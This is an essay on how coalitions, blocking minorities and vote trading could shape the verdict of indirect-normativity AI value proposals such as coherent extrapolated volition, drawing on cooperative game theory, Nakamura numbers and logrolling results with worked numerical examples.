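# Coalition Formation and Vote Trading Among Idealised Deliberators

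## Idealised deliberators and the verdict they produce

Some proposals for giving an advanced AI its goals describe a procedure for finding the goals instead of writing them down. The procedure is to work out what actual people would conclude if they knew more and had longer to think, combine their conclusions into one answer, and have the AI act on it. This approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

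An idealised deliberator is a simulated or modelled version of a real person, with more knowledge, time and reflection than that person has. The extrapolation procedure is the whole process that derives idealised deliberators from actual people, and then derives a single output from the deliberators' conclusions. The verdict is that output, and the AI would act on it.

Idealised deliberators may still disagree. If they do, some might ally, trade support or threaten one another, and the verdict would then depend partly on who allied with whom. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can secure by acting together, and social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many preferences into one decision, both cover such behaviour in general, but hardly anyone has applied either to idealised deliberators. The founding proposals contain little about decision rules, and much of the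 commentary on them is in forum threads. Nobody has run an extrapolation procedure on real people, so claims about how idealised deliberators would behave are inferences from theorems about abstract voters or from experiments on ordinary people. These inferences can fail because idealisation changes things those results depend on, such as people's knowledge, patience and bargaining skill.

### Why start from idealised people

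The usual argument begins with the difficulty of specifying human values directly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, considers a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of affairs. Human values are difficult to express in that form. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a programmer who writes down ten moral principles captures ten of them at best. The AI would disregard the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

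Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had two other worries. The first was that the programmers' morals might be wrong in ways they could not see, as the morals of slave-holding societies were, and that an AI that faithfully followed those morals would make the error permanent. The second was that programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. To find a rule that does not favour its author, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who feared they would botch such an AI, and asked what advice they would give an atheist with the same job. Telling the atheist to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he would refuse. They could sensibly ask him to distrust his present self, work out what a wiser version of himself would want, and include everyone in the world in the exercise. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take that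 advice himself.

Working out what someone would want is easiest to explain with one person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Mistakes about oneself also count. The LessWrong entry on *normative extrapolated volition* imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. A printout of that person's emotions would reveal bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and the campaign would lose its appeal.

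Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone at once. It is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would reject that wish once the hatred faded, CEV would not count the wish. The last condition, growing up together, matters most for coalitions. Real people change by arguing and living with others, so Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to model their interactions rather than extrapolate who each person would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. He wanted this partly for realism and partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The procedure may also leave out some social dynamics, and Yudkowsky gives the example of the search for the most appealing trash-talk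 television show.

### Coherence is not a head count

Once the AI has modelled all these people, it has to decide where they agree firmly enough for it to act. Yudkowsky called this agreement coherence and said that it was not a simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. If weights simply added up, which he did not claim, each member of the smaller group would count as much as six members of the larger.

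The judgement depends on spread, muddle and distance. Spread is the unpredictability of an extrapolation that might go several ways. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a man who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. Yudkowsky described the three quantities as ad hoc and stated what raises or lowers coherence, but gave no formula for combining them.

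Yudkowsky also required less consensus for ruling out a narrow range of futures than for steering humanity into one. For example, if people's very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he considers that a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Where spread and muddle make the extrapolation too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

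In a passage he added to the essay after two days, Yudkowsky reclassified these rules as features of a pleasant future society. The starting procedure might include them only if they did not obstruct it. He now thought a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the procedure outright, without anything like a political compromise. Elsewhere in the same essay, he wrote of the "majority volition" deciding whether chimpanzees become citizens. CEV therefore has no settled decision rule, and the revision makes any alliance more consequential, because a group that wins decisively once could choose the rules for every later round.

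### Christiano's single deliberator

The second design needs far fewer people. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) looked for a goal precise enough to write down completely. He claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously given a precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He did not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

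*Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading group's guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the mechanism. Someone collects high-resolution data about one real human. A virtual human is then defined as the simplest mathematical system that would match the data. The definition supposes that this virtual human has a great deal of computing power and can create virtual copies of himself. The AI's goal is whatever value function he would report. The AI pursues that goal as best it currently understands it, and has a motive to learn more about what he would report.

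The simulated people in this design are therefore one person and any copies he makes. At the moment of copying, they are the purest case of a bloc, a set of deliberators who act alike without a deal because they want the same thing. A coalition is a set of deliberators, possibly with different aims, who agree to act together. Copies could form one or more rival coalitions if long reflection caused their aims to diverge. But the original virtual human controls the report, so a faction of copies would have power only if he gave it to them, for example by promising to abide by their vote. Most of the political risk in Christiano's design comes earlier, in the choice of whose brain to scan.

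### Who can act strategically

Designs like these divide into three architectures, and they leave deliberators very different room for manoeuvre.

Under separate extrapolation, the AI models each person alone and then combines the results. If it reads each conclusion directly from its model of the mind, the deliberator cannot act strategically, because wanting something is not an act that he can withhold, time or sell. Blocs still matter, since a thousand people with the same wish count for more than ten, but their influence comes from what their members want. If the AI instead asks each deliberator to report his conclusion, he has a little room for strategy. If he knows how the AI will combine the reports, he can shade his own, even in complete isolation.

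In a voting assembly, the deliberators meet, talk and cast ballots, and the count determines the verdict. Each deliberator takes the others' actions into account when choosing their own. They can vote against their real opinion, promise support on one question in return for support on another, or agree on a common slate beforehand. Nearly all proven results about voting apply directly to such an assembly, provided that idealised deliberators satisfy their assumptions about preferences and information.

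Delegate bargaining replaces voters with negotiators. Each delegate represents one person's idealised values and tries to get the best agreement for them. The verdict is the agreement the delegates reach or, if they reach none, a fallback fixed in advance. A parliamentary version of CEV takes this form. A delegate's whole job is to bargain strategically, even if the person they represent would never have haggled.

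The 2004 version of CEV does not fit neatly into any of the three. It resembles separate extrapolation in that nobody votes and the AI measures coherence from outside, but the people it models have spent a long time together. If they know what the exercise is for, they might argue to influence the result, or cultivate strong and settled wishes because such wishes count for more. Whether that happens depends on which interactions the procedure models. A designer could try to leave out alliance-building, as Yudkowsky left out trash television, but it is hard to see how to remove alliances while keeping the persuasion and friendship he wanted to include.

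### When coalitions matter

Coalitions can change a verdict only if the parties still disagree after idealisation, the rule rewards joint support, and the parties can coordinate.

The proposals contain hopes but little evidence about whether idealised deliberators would still disagree. Yudkowsky expected that if there were a chain of moral reasoning any open-minded person must accept, CEV would find it, and the deliberators would then form one bloc with nothing to trade. He thought such a grand unifying theory quite unlikely. In his al-Qaeda example, the programmers can accept a worldwide extrapolation because they expect everyone to converge on Islam, while he is prepared for everyone to end up atheist. At most one side can be right. People who disagree can accept the procedure because each side expects to win, so their acceptance is no sign that they would converge.

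Plain majority rule meets the condition about joint support most strongly, because 51 per cent acting together take everything. Coherence meets it less strongly. Added agreement strengthens a wish, and a group too small to enact anything may still be large enough to block. The condition is much weaker if each person's volition governs only that person's own life. Yudkowsky considered this as a guard against what he called a tyranny of the extrapolated majority, but rejected it as a starting point because it cannot be undone. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals whose wishes are kept separate cannot revise the rules that separate them.

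To coordinate, parties must know roughly what the others want, have a way to reach agreement, and have some reason to expect the others to keep their word. An assembly or a bargaining table gives them a way to reach agreement, but separate extrapolation does not, so coalitions mostly cannot dominate a verdict under it. A bloc can dominate under any of the three architectures because it does not need to meet these conditions.

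### Distorted compared with what?

A verdict is distorted if alliances moved it away from what it should have been, and there are at least four benchmarks for what it should have been. One is the result of a sincere question-by-question vote, in which every deliberator backs the answer he really favours on each question and the majority wins. Another is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, though sometimes none exists. A third is the outcome with the largest sum of benefits, which requires a common scale for how much different people gain. A fourth is the correct answer, if the question has one that does not depend on what anybody wants.

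An invented case shows how much these can differ. Ana, Ben and Cleo must decide whether people may copy their own minds and whether they may leave for places beyond the reach of shared law. Ana wants copying and Ben wants exit, but both fear allowing the two together, because nobody could then protect the copies. Cleo thinks each freedom is worth having only with the other. The numbers are the benefits to each person.

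| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Exit only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose each deliberator votes on each question according to their favourite outcome. Copying passes with the votes of Ana and Cleo, and exit passes with those of Ben and Cleo, so the sincere vote grants both freedoms, the outcome Ana and Ben rank last. The Condorcet winner is granting neither freedom, which beats granting both with the votes of Ana and Ben, copying only with those of Ben and Cleo, and exit only with those of Ana and Cleo. Copying only has the largest sum. If there is a moral fact of the matter, the right outcome could be exit only.

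If Ana and Ben agree to vote no on both questions, the verdict changes from both freedoms to neither. Their coalition distorts the verdict if the standard is the sincere vote, but corrects it if the standard is the Condorcet winner. The deal also raises the sum from 4 to 9, still short of 12. If exit alone is correct, the verdict is wrong both before and after the deal.

The correct-answer benchmark also changes how much the number of people who agree matters. When deliberators' agreement is treated as evidence about a fact, it is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it. A thousand copies of one man who reason alike provide little more evidence than he does alone, however large a bloc they make in a vote.

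Part of the conflict in the example comes from preferences that are not separable. Ben wants exit if copying is barred (4 against 3) but opposes it if copying is allowed (0 against 1). With separable preferences, the first two benchmarks cannot select different outcomes. Suppose the number of voters is odd and there are no ties in their preferences. If an outcome goes against the majority on some question, a majority prefers the same outcome with that answer switched, so the original is not a Condorcet winner. The outcome of the question-by-question vote is therefore the only possible Condorcet winner, and if some other package beats it, there is none. The sum of benefits can still favour a different outcome. When 51 deliberators who barely care outvote 49 who care intensely, both majority benchmarks select the outcome the 51 want, but the sum of benefits is higher for the outcome the 49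 want. Yudkowsky's coherence might also favour the latter.

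## When one coalition can decide the verdict

Whether 51 deliberators can impose a verdict on 49 others depends first on the decision rule. Game theorists use a model called a simple game to describe which coalitions can pass a proposal under a given rule. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines a simple game as a finite set of players together with a function that assigns each coalition a 1 if it can pass a proposal and a 0 if it cannot. The empty coalition gets a 0, the coalition of all players gets a 1, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The model does not include the players' preferences or the strength of those preferences.

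A losing coalition is a blocking coalition if the people outside it are also too few to win. Although it cannot pass anything on its own, nothing can pass without some of its members. Among 100 deliberators with one vote each, a quota of 51 lets any 51 win, and a group of exactly 50 can block. With a quota of 80, any group of 21 to 79 can block. A deliberator who belongs to every winning coalition has a veto, so a unanimity rule gives everyone a veto.

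A voting assembly with a fixed quota is a simple game. Separate extrapolation is also one if the AI only counts the conclusions it reads, and delegate bargaining is one if enough delegates can bind the rest. Yudkowsky's coherence does not fit the model, because a group's success under it depends on how strong and clear its wishes are as well as on who belongs to the group.

### Stable and unstable verdicts

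The core is the set of outcomes that no winning coalition would agree to replace. An outcome is outside the core if every member of some winning coalition prefers the same alternative.

If a solid majority of 51 out of 100 deliberators shares one favourite outcome and the quota is 51, that favourite is the only outcome in the core, however strongly the other 49 object. Replacing it would take 51 people who prefer something else, so at least one member of the majority would have to join the 49, and no member has a reason to. Every other outcome is outside the core because the 51 would all vote to replace it with their favourite.

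Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo must divide one unit of computing power, that each wants as much as possible, and that any two of them can decide. If Ana and Ben together have less than the whole unit, they can agree to take Cleo's share and split it. A stable division must therefore give Ana and Ben the whole unit between them. The same is true of Ben and Cleo, and of Ana and Cleo. If their shares are a, b and c, then a + b, b + c and a + c must each equal 1. Adding the three equations gives 2(a + b + c) = 3, so the shares would have to total 1.5. There is only one unit, so no division is stable and the core is empty.

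Bargaining over the unit can cycle indefinitely. Starting from equal thirds, Ana and Ben can agree to take half each and leave Cleo with nothing. Cleo can then offer Ben 0.6 and keep 0.4. Ana, who now has nothing, can offer Cleo 0.5 and take the other half. A deadline or a rule about who makes the last offer would produce a verdict even though the core is empty. But some pair would always have preferred a different verdict, and the result would depend on the stopping rule as much as on what the three wanted.

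Both results hold for any voters with these preferences, however wise or patient they are. Idealisation could change the outcome only by changing what voters want or what they are willing to do with their votes.

A solid majority makes the verdict predictable and leaves the minority with nothing to bargain with. In the division, anyone can lose their share, but no one is permanently excluded, because a person with nothing can always win over one member of the ruling pair with a better offer. That protection ends when the AI acts, so if deliberation happens to stop while Cleo is excluded, she may stay excluded.

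### How many options a quota can handle

In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a general result about when such instability can occur. It uses what is now called the Nakamura number, the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. For n equal voters and a quota of q, Freixas and Kurz give this number as n/(n − q), rounded up. Each winning coalition leaves out at most n − q voters. For several coalitions to have no common member, every voter must be missing from at least one of them, so the omissions must add up to at least n.

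With five voters and a quota of three, any two winning coalitions overlap, so the number is at least 3. No voter belongs to all three of the coalitions {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,2,4,5}, so the number is exactly 3. For 100 deliberators, a quota of 51 gives 100/49, or about 2.04, which rounds up to 3. A quota of 80 gives 100/20, which is 5.

*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) states the theorem that the core is non-empty for every combination of acyclic individual preferences if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. Preferences are acyclic if they never run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

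Five options show how a quota of 80 can fail. Divide 100 deliberators into five groups of 20 with these rankings:

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B |
| 4 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 5 | E, A, B, C, D |

The 80 people outside group 2 prefer A to B. A different coalition of 80 prefers B to C, and the same holds for C over D, D over E and E over A. For every option, 80 people, the full quota, prefer some other option, so none is stable. Four options cannot produce such a circle. A circle of four would need at most four coalitions of 80, which together leave out at most 80 people. At least 20 people would therefore belong to every coalition, and their own preferences would have to run in a circle.

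| Quota among 100 | Nakamura number | Most options with a guaranteed stable outcome | Fewest people who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 100 | infinite | any finite number | 1 |

An extrapolation procedure would have far more than four options. Three yes-or-no questions already make eight packages, and guaranteeing a stable package among eight takes a quota of 88 out of 100. Ten questions make 1,024 packages. For 100 deliberators, only unanimity would then guarantee stability, and for a population of billions the quota would have to exceed 99.9 per cent. An assembly with a lower quota can still be stable. If there is a solid majority, a stable outcome exists for any number of options, and stability is also easier to reach when opinions vary along a single dimension.

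Freixas and Kurz note that if nobody has a veto and the Nakamura number is above 3, the voters can split so that neither side wins. A rule without vetoes can therefore guarantee stability among three or more options only if it sometimes allows deadlock.

### Why winning coalitions might shrink

When no solid majority exists, organisers have to assemble a winning coalition and decide how many people to include. The American political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that they would include just enough to win. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, lists the conditions Riker attached to this "size principle": the game is zero-sum (whatever the winners gain, the losers lose), members can make side payments to one another, and players are rational and have perfect information.

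Suppose each of 100 deliberators owns one unit of some resource, and a winning coalition can seize the losers' units and share them equally. A coalition of 60 takes 40 units, a gain of about 0.67 each. If it expels nine members, the remaining 51 take 49 units and gain about 0.96 each. A coalition of all 100 gains nothing, because there is nobody to take from. Riker thought the Democratic-Republican Party was in roughly this position after the War of 1812. With the rival Federalists gone, nearly everyone claimed to belong to it, and in Riker's account Andrew Jackson drove some members out to make membership worthwhile.

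Riker expected poor information to make coalitions larger. In his example, as Damiani describes it, there are 101 players, and a coalition needs 51 to win. Two loyal groups have 48 members each, and the other five players are uncommitted. Each group needs three of the five, but because it doesn't know which offers they will accept, it does better to approach four or all five. Idealised deliberators know more than real people, so if the rest of Riker's model fits them, they would build narrower coalitions and leave more people out.

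But the proof of the principle is weak. Robert Butterworth, in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, gave counter-examples and judged it unsound in general. He could show only an upper limit on how many players gain, which does not make the winning coalition minimal. Shepsle, in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, replied that Butterworth's analysis had an important omission and tied the claims about coalition size to a particular solution theory for zero-sum games. According to Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a later formal proof by Richard McKelvey remained largely unpublished.

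Whether extrapolated deliberators would expel surplus members from a winning coalition depends on what the verdict is about. If the verdict divides a fixed stock of matter and energy among people who each want more, expelling someone benefits those who remain. If it ends a disease, each of 90 supporters benefits as much as each of 51 would, so there is no reason to expel anyone. The gain from expulsion also disappears if the deliberators care about the people they would leave out, and CEV extrapolates people towards who they wish they were partly in the hope that they will care about others in this way.

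Even selfish deliberators might hesitate to exclude anyone if a winning coalition can rewrite the rules. Among four people under majority rule, three could exclude the fourth and decide everything themselves, but then two of them could exclude the third. Anyone who foresees this and is unsure of being in the final pair has a reason to keep the fourth person in. Members of a solid majority don't have this worry because they want the same thing.

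### The barely interested majority

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, turns the solid-majority case into an objection to a class of AI designs. He considers a powerful AI that acts on the wishes of billions of extrapolated humans and satisfies the Condorcet criterion, so it always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. If 51 per cent of the people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, that outcome beats every alternative and the AI carries it out. A mild preference is enough because the criterion depends on how many people prefer one outcome to another, not on how strongly they prefer it.

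Cederborg also considers a version of the criterion, due to Scott Garrabrant, in which the AI chooses between lotteries over outcomes. This does not help, because the majority prefers a guarantee of its favourite outcome to any lottery that could produce something worse. The winning lottery therefore guarantees that favourite.

Democracies use majority votes without this result, and Cederborg attributes the difference to the obstacles and risks a majority faces. Elected officials hold limited offices and face formal and informal checks. No government can start oppressing 49 per cent of its people without endangering itself, and a majority that barely cares about a policy will not vote for it if it leads to civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that deterrent. Settling votes by chance would restore some uncertainty but would create a different problem with threats.

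The deduction is valid, even under weaker assumptions than Cederborg's. The 51 per cent need only share a first choice and can disagree about everything else. But that first choice has to be a complete verdict, covering every question the AI will settle, so a small disagreement within the majority can undo the result.

Suppose the verdict must also decide whether distant galaxies become wilderness or cities. Of the 51, 26 want wilderness and 25 want cities, and all of them care more about this than about the persecution they mildly favour. The other 49 care only about avoiding persecution. If the proposal is wilderness with persecution, the 25 and the 49 can replace it with cities without persecution. The 51 can then replace that with cities with persecution, the 26 and the 49 can replace that with wilderness without persecution, and the 51 can return to wilderness with persecution. Every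 option loses to another, so the core is empty. The 49 are still not safe, but they can now offer their votes on galaxies to whichever faction agrees not to persecute them.

Cederborg's majority is therefore dangerous because it is united. If its members disagreed among themselves about anything, their indifference would make it easier for the minority to trade for their votes. Whether idealisation would produce such a united majority is an open empirical question. Cederborg suggests that it might, because many individuals may turn out to value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. Extrapolation could then enlarge a narrow majority and remove the internal disagreements that would have given the minority some leverage.

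### Yudkowsky's 80 per cent

Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in the 2004 essay. He imagined that only 20 per cent of humanity is nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80 per cent would be too selfish to vote for making everyone miserable, themselves included. But they might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, because the rule would not harm the selfish. If the 80 per cent formed one coherent unit, they might also vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

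He doubted that most people have no wish to be better, though he called his own evidence for this worthless. He also argued that benevolence adds up across people while hatred tends to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, pull the same way. This is a reason to expect mutual hatreds to produce no verdict, but it doesn't protect a small group that everyone else dislikes, because that dislike all points in one direction.

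When a questioner said that the 80/20 case made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to protect minorities by writing rights into the starting procedure. He argued that an AI has no source for inalienable rights except people's opinions, so a programmer who writes a bill of rights is imposing his own opinions on humanity. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He also didn't think that overriding a minority was always bad. An infant's own extrapolated volition might not include a wish to grow into an ordinary human adult, and he thought a 95 per cent majority might reasonably insist on raising the child anyway.

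The argument about error is a strong one, since a mistaken right could be permanent. But Yudkowsky expected humanity to add a bill of rights later, and that does not solve the 80/20 case, because the selfish 80 per cent would write it. Leaving rights out also does not make the programmers neutral because, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the essay, they are still making a decision when they hand decisions to humanity and when they choose how many people it takes to win.

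His second safeguard was a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the process, but could not edit the verdict. The programmers could also halt the process and try another version, but he thought they should allow themselves only about three attempts, since retrying repeatedly would amount to picking the outcome they liked.

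A judge of this kind could stop a catastrophe such as the torture rule, provided the prediction showed it plainly. Lesser unfairness is harder to stop. If refusing a verdict means going without the AI's help, a judge who fears human extinction has a reason to accept one that treats a fifth of humanity badly. A majority that knew about the judge could aim for the verdict most favourable to itself that he would still pass. Yudkowsky himself wrote that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled at interracial marriage in the America of 2000, and he was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. A judge who refuses whatever horrifies him would therefore stop good verdicts as well as bad ones. His veto also does not stabilise the deliberation, because he judges only its final product and has no part in choosing between the proposals under discussion.

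Yudkowsky's principle that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence" best answers Cederborg. Under the Condorcet criterion, a 51 per cent majority with only a faint wish to persecute the rest would win, whereas under Yudkowsky's principle the 49 per cent who are desperate to avoid persecution would easily block it. Twenty per cent might block a lukewarm majority of 80 per cent. Whether they could block one with strong and settled wishes is unclear, since he gave no formula. Blocking also only stops the AI from acting, so it will not protect the 20 per cent if the majority can oppress them without the AI's help.

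Yudkowsky weakened this protection when he made the coherence rules optional in his revision. His reason was that if every change to the rules requires compromise, then so does removing that requirement, which entrenches it.

### What a higher quota protects

A supermajority quota is the simplest way to add some of the same protection to a vote. With 100 deliberators, raising the quota from 51 to 80 stops majorities of 51 to 79 from acting alone and lets any 21 people block. This solves the problem in Cederborg's example, where 51 people would no longer be enough to win. It doesn't help in Yudkowsky's example, where the hostile unit has exactly 80 members. A quota of 81 would let the other 20 block, but a group of 19 would still be defenceless. A quota protects only groups large enough to block, so protecting every individual requires unanimity.

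Blocking preserves whatever happens when no coalition wins. When Ana, Ben and Cleo divide one unit, unanimity makes every full division stable, including one that gives everything to Ana, because any change would leave someone with less and that person would refuse. The higher quota ends the endless bargaining but does not make the result fairer. If existing law stands until 80 of 100 deliberators agree to change it, 21 slaveholders can keep slavery legal after the other 79 have concluded that it is an atrocity. Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to detect wrongs that the present generation does not recognise, and a high quota makes those wrongs harder to correct.

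A designer could choose a better starting point, such as a rule that nobody may harm anyone else, and require 80 votes to depart from it. The quota would then protect people instead of existing institutions. But the designer would have to decide what counts as harm, which is close to writing the bill of rights that Yudkowsky refused to write.

The quota also needs protection. If 51 votes are enough to change it, a coalition of 51 that votes together can lower it to 51 and then decide every verdict alone. But if changing it takes 80 votes, 21 people can keep the rule in place indefinitely, even if the other 79 conclude that it was a mistake.

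## Vote trading across questions

When one verdict settles many questions, deliberators can trade votes. Someone who cares a lot about one question and little about another can offer their vote on the second in return for someone else's vote on the first. Vote trading, also called logrolling, can produce majorities for proposals that most people oppose. Like other deals, it can arise in a voting assembly or at a bargaining table, but not under separate extrapolation.

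Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on two proposals. If X passes, Ana gains 3 and Ben and Cleo lose 2 each. If Y passes, Ben gains 3 and Ana and Cleo lose 2 each. If everyone votes sincerely, both fail by two votes to one. But if Ana votes for Y in return for Ben's vote for X, both pass. Ana and Ben then each gain 1 overall and Cleo loses 4, so the total falls by 2. If opponents lost only 1 on each proposal, the same trade would give Ana and Ben a net gain of 2 each and Cleo a loss of 2, so the total would rise by 2.

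| Outcome | Ana, Ben, Cleo (cost 2) | Sum | Ana, Ben, Cleo (cost 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| X only | 3, −2, −2 | −1 | 3, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Y only | −2, 3, −2 | −1 | −1, 3, −1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1, −4 | −2 | 2, 2, −2 | 2 |

Ana and Ben gain from the trade whenever the loss to each opponent is below 3. The group's total rises only if that loss is below 1.5, because each proposal has two opponents. Between 1.5 and 3, the trade benefits Ana and Ben but lowers the group's total. Ana and Ben have no reason to treat that range differently, since they don't take Cleo's losses into account.

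If the standard is the sincere vote, the trade distorts the verdict whether the cost is 1 or 2. If the standard is the sum of benefits, the trade makes the verdict worse when the cost is 2 and better when it is 1.

### The cycle behind the trade

There is no Condorcet winner here to use as a standard. Ana and Ben prefer both proposals to neither. Ana and Cleo prefer X alone to both, because they avoid the cost of Y. Ben and Cleo prefer neither to X alone, which completes a cycle. Lowering the cost to 1 changes nobody's ranking, so the cycle remains even when the trade raises the total.

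Such cycles are closely connected with vote trading. Preferences are separable here, so again only the sincere result can be a Condorcet winner. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) trace this observation to R. E. Park in 1967 and to Joseph Kadane, who derived it independently in 1972. So if a majority prefers the result of some deal to the sincere result, there is no Condorcet winner. The converse also holds if there are no ties, because without a Condorcet winner, some majority prefers another package to the sincere result and can pass that package by voting together.

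Kadane, Peter Bernholz and Thomas Schwartz, among others, connected stable vote trading with the Condorcet winner. John Ferejohn denied any logical connection in an unpublished 1974 note. The connection holds for trades that a majority prefers, and with three voters any two traders are a majority. In a committee of five, however, a trade can benefit only two people, and such trades can occur even when a Condorcet winner exists.

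### The case for trading and its paradox

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A majority vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. But when voters face many decisions and have different priorities, trading lets each gain influence where they care most. The version of the example with a cost of 1 fits their argument. A designer might also welcome trading in an extrapolation procedure because people who trade votes reveal something about their priorities without anyone having to measure them.

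According to Casella and Macé, Tullock also claimed that trading would reach the Condorcet winner if one existed and would end majority cycles if none did. Even if the first claim is true, it implies little benefit from trading, because with separable preferences sincere voting already selects any Condorcet winner. Trading can only keep that outcome, return to it or move away from it.

William Riker and Steven Brams answered the optimists in 1973 with what they called the paradox of vote trading. In their example, three voters face six proposals. Each voter gains 3 from two of the proposals, gains 2 from another two and loses 4 from the remaining two. Each proposal has two supporters and one opponent, so all six pass under sincere voting and each voter has a net gain of 2.

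Suppose there are three voters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and each pair can trade votes on two proposals. Of Ben and Cleo's two proposals, Ben would gain 2 from the first and Cleo would lose 4, while Cleo would gain 2 from the second and Ben would lose 4. If each agrees to vote against the proposal they mildly like, both proposals fail, and each gives up a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4. Ana would have gained 3 from each proposal, so she loses 6. The other two pairs can then do the same.

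| Stage | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After Ben and Cleo trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Ana and Ben trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After Ana and Cleo trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three people gains 2 from each of the two trades they make and loses 6 from the trade between the other two. Every trade helps the people who make it, but all three end up 2 worse off than if nobody had traded. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook tested such examples with laboratory subjects in 1980. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2010) reports their conclusion that these losses also occur in practice.

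### When trading comes to rest

Riker and Brams allowed only trades between pairs, and suspected that trading would never stabilise if larger deals were allowed. *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2019) proved that trading can always reach a stable end. In its model, an odd number of voters with separable preferences face several yes-or-no proposals, each decided by a majority of votes. Votes are like paper ballots, each marked with the proposal it is for. Voters can hand ballots over permanently, so nobody can break a deal, a guarantee that idealised deliberators might lack.

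A vote allocation records how many ballots each voter holds on each proposal. Voters would cast all their ballots for the side they favour, so each allocation determines the outcome. A coalition has a blocking trade if its members can redistribute ballots among themselves and reach an outcome they all strictly prefer. The coalition can be any size, and its members need not trade ballots one for one. Voters make one blocking trade after another, judging each as if the vote came immediately afterwards. An allocation is stable when no coalition has a blocking trade, which is the idea of the core applied to ballot holdings.

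In the X and Y example, Ben gives Ana his ballot on X and receives hers on Y. Ana now holds two ballots on X, Ben holds two on Y, and Cleo has one on each. Ana and Cleo would prefer X alone to both proposals, but defeating Y takes two ballots and they have only one between them. Ben and Cleo would prefer Y alone, but likewise cannot defeat X. No other coalition has a blocking trade, so the allocation is stable, with payoffs of 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −4 for Cleo. The cycle in their preferences remains, but Ana and Ben have traded away the ballots either would need to continue it with Cleo.

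The theorem holds for any number of voters and proposals, any separable preferences and any restriction on which coalitions may form. Some finite sequence of blocking trades leads from any starting allocation to a stable one. The proof gives each voter a score, calculated by multiplying the number of ballots they hold on each proposal by how much they care about it, then adding the results. Ana's score starts at 3 + 2 = 5 and rises to 2 × 3 = 6 after the trade. It cannot exceed 15, because there are only three ballots on each proposal. If every trade raised the scores of those who made it, trading would have to end. Some trades lower a score, but Casella and Palfrey construct a path on which each voter's score falls only a finite number of times.

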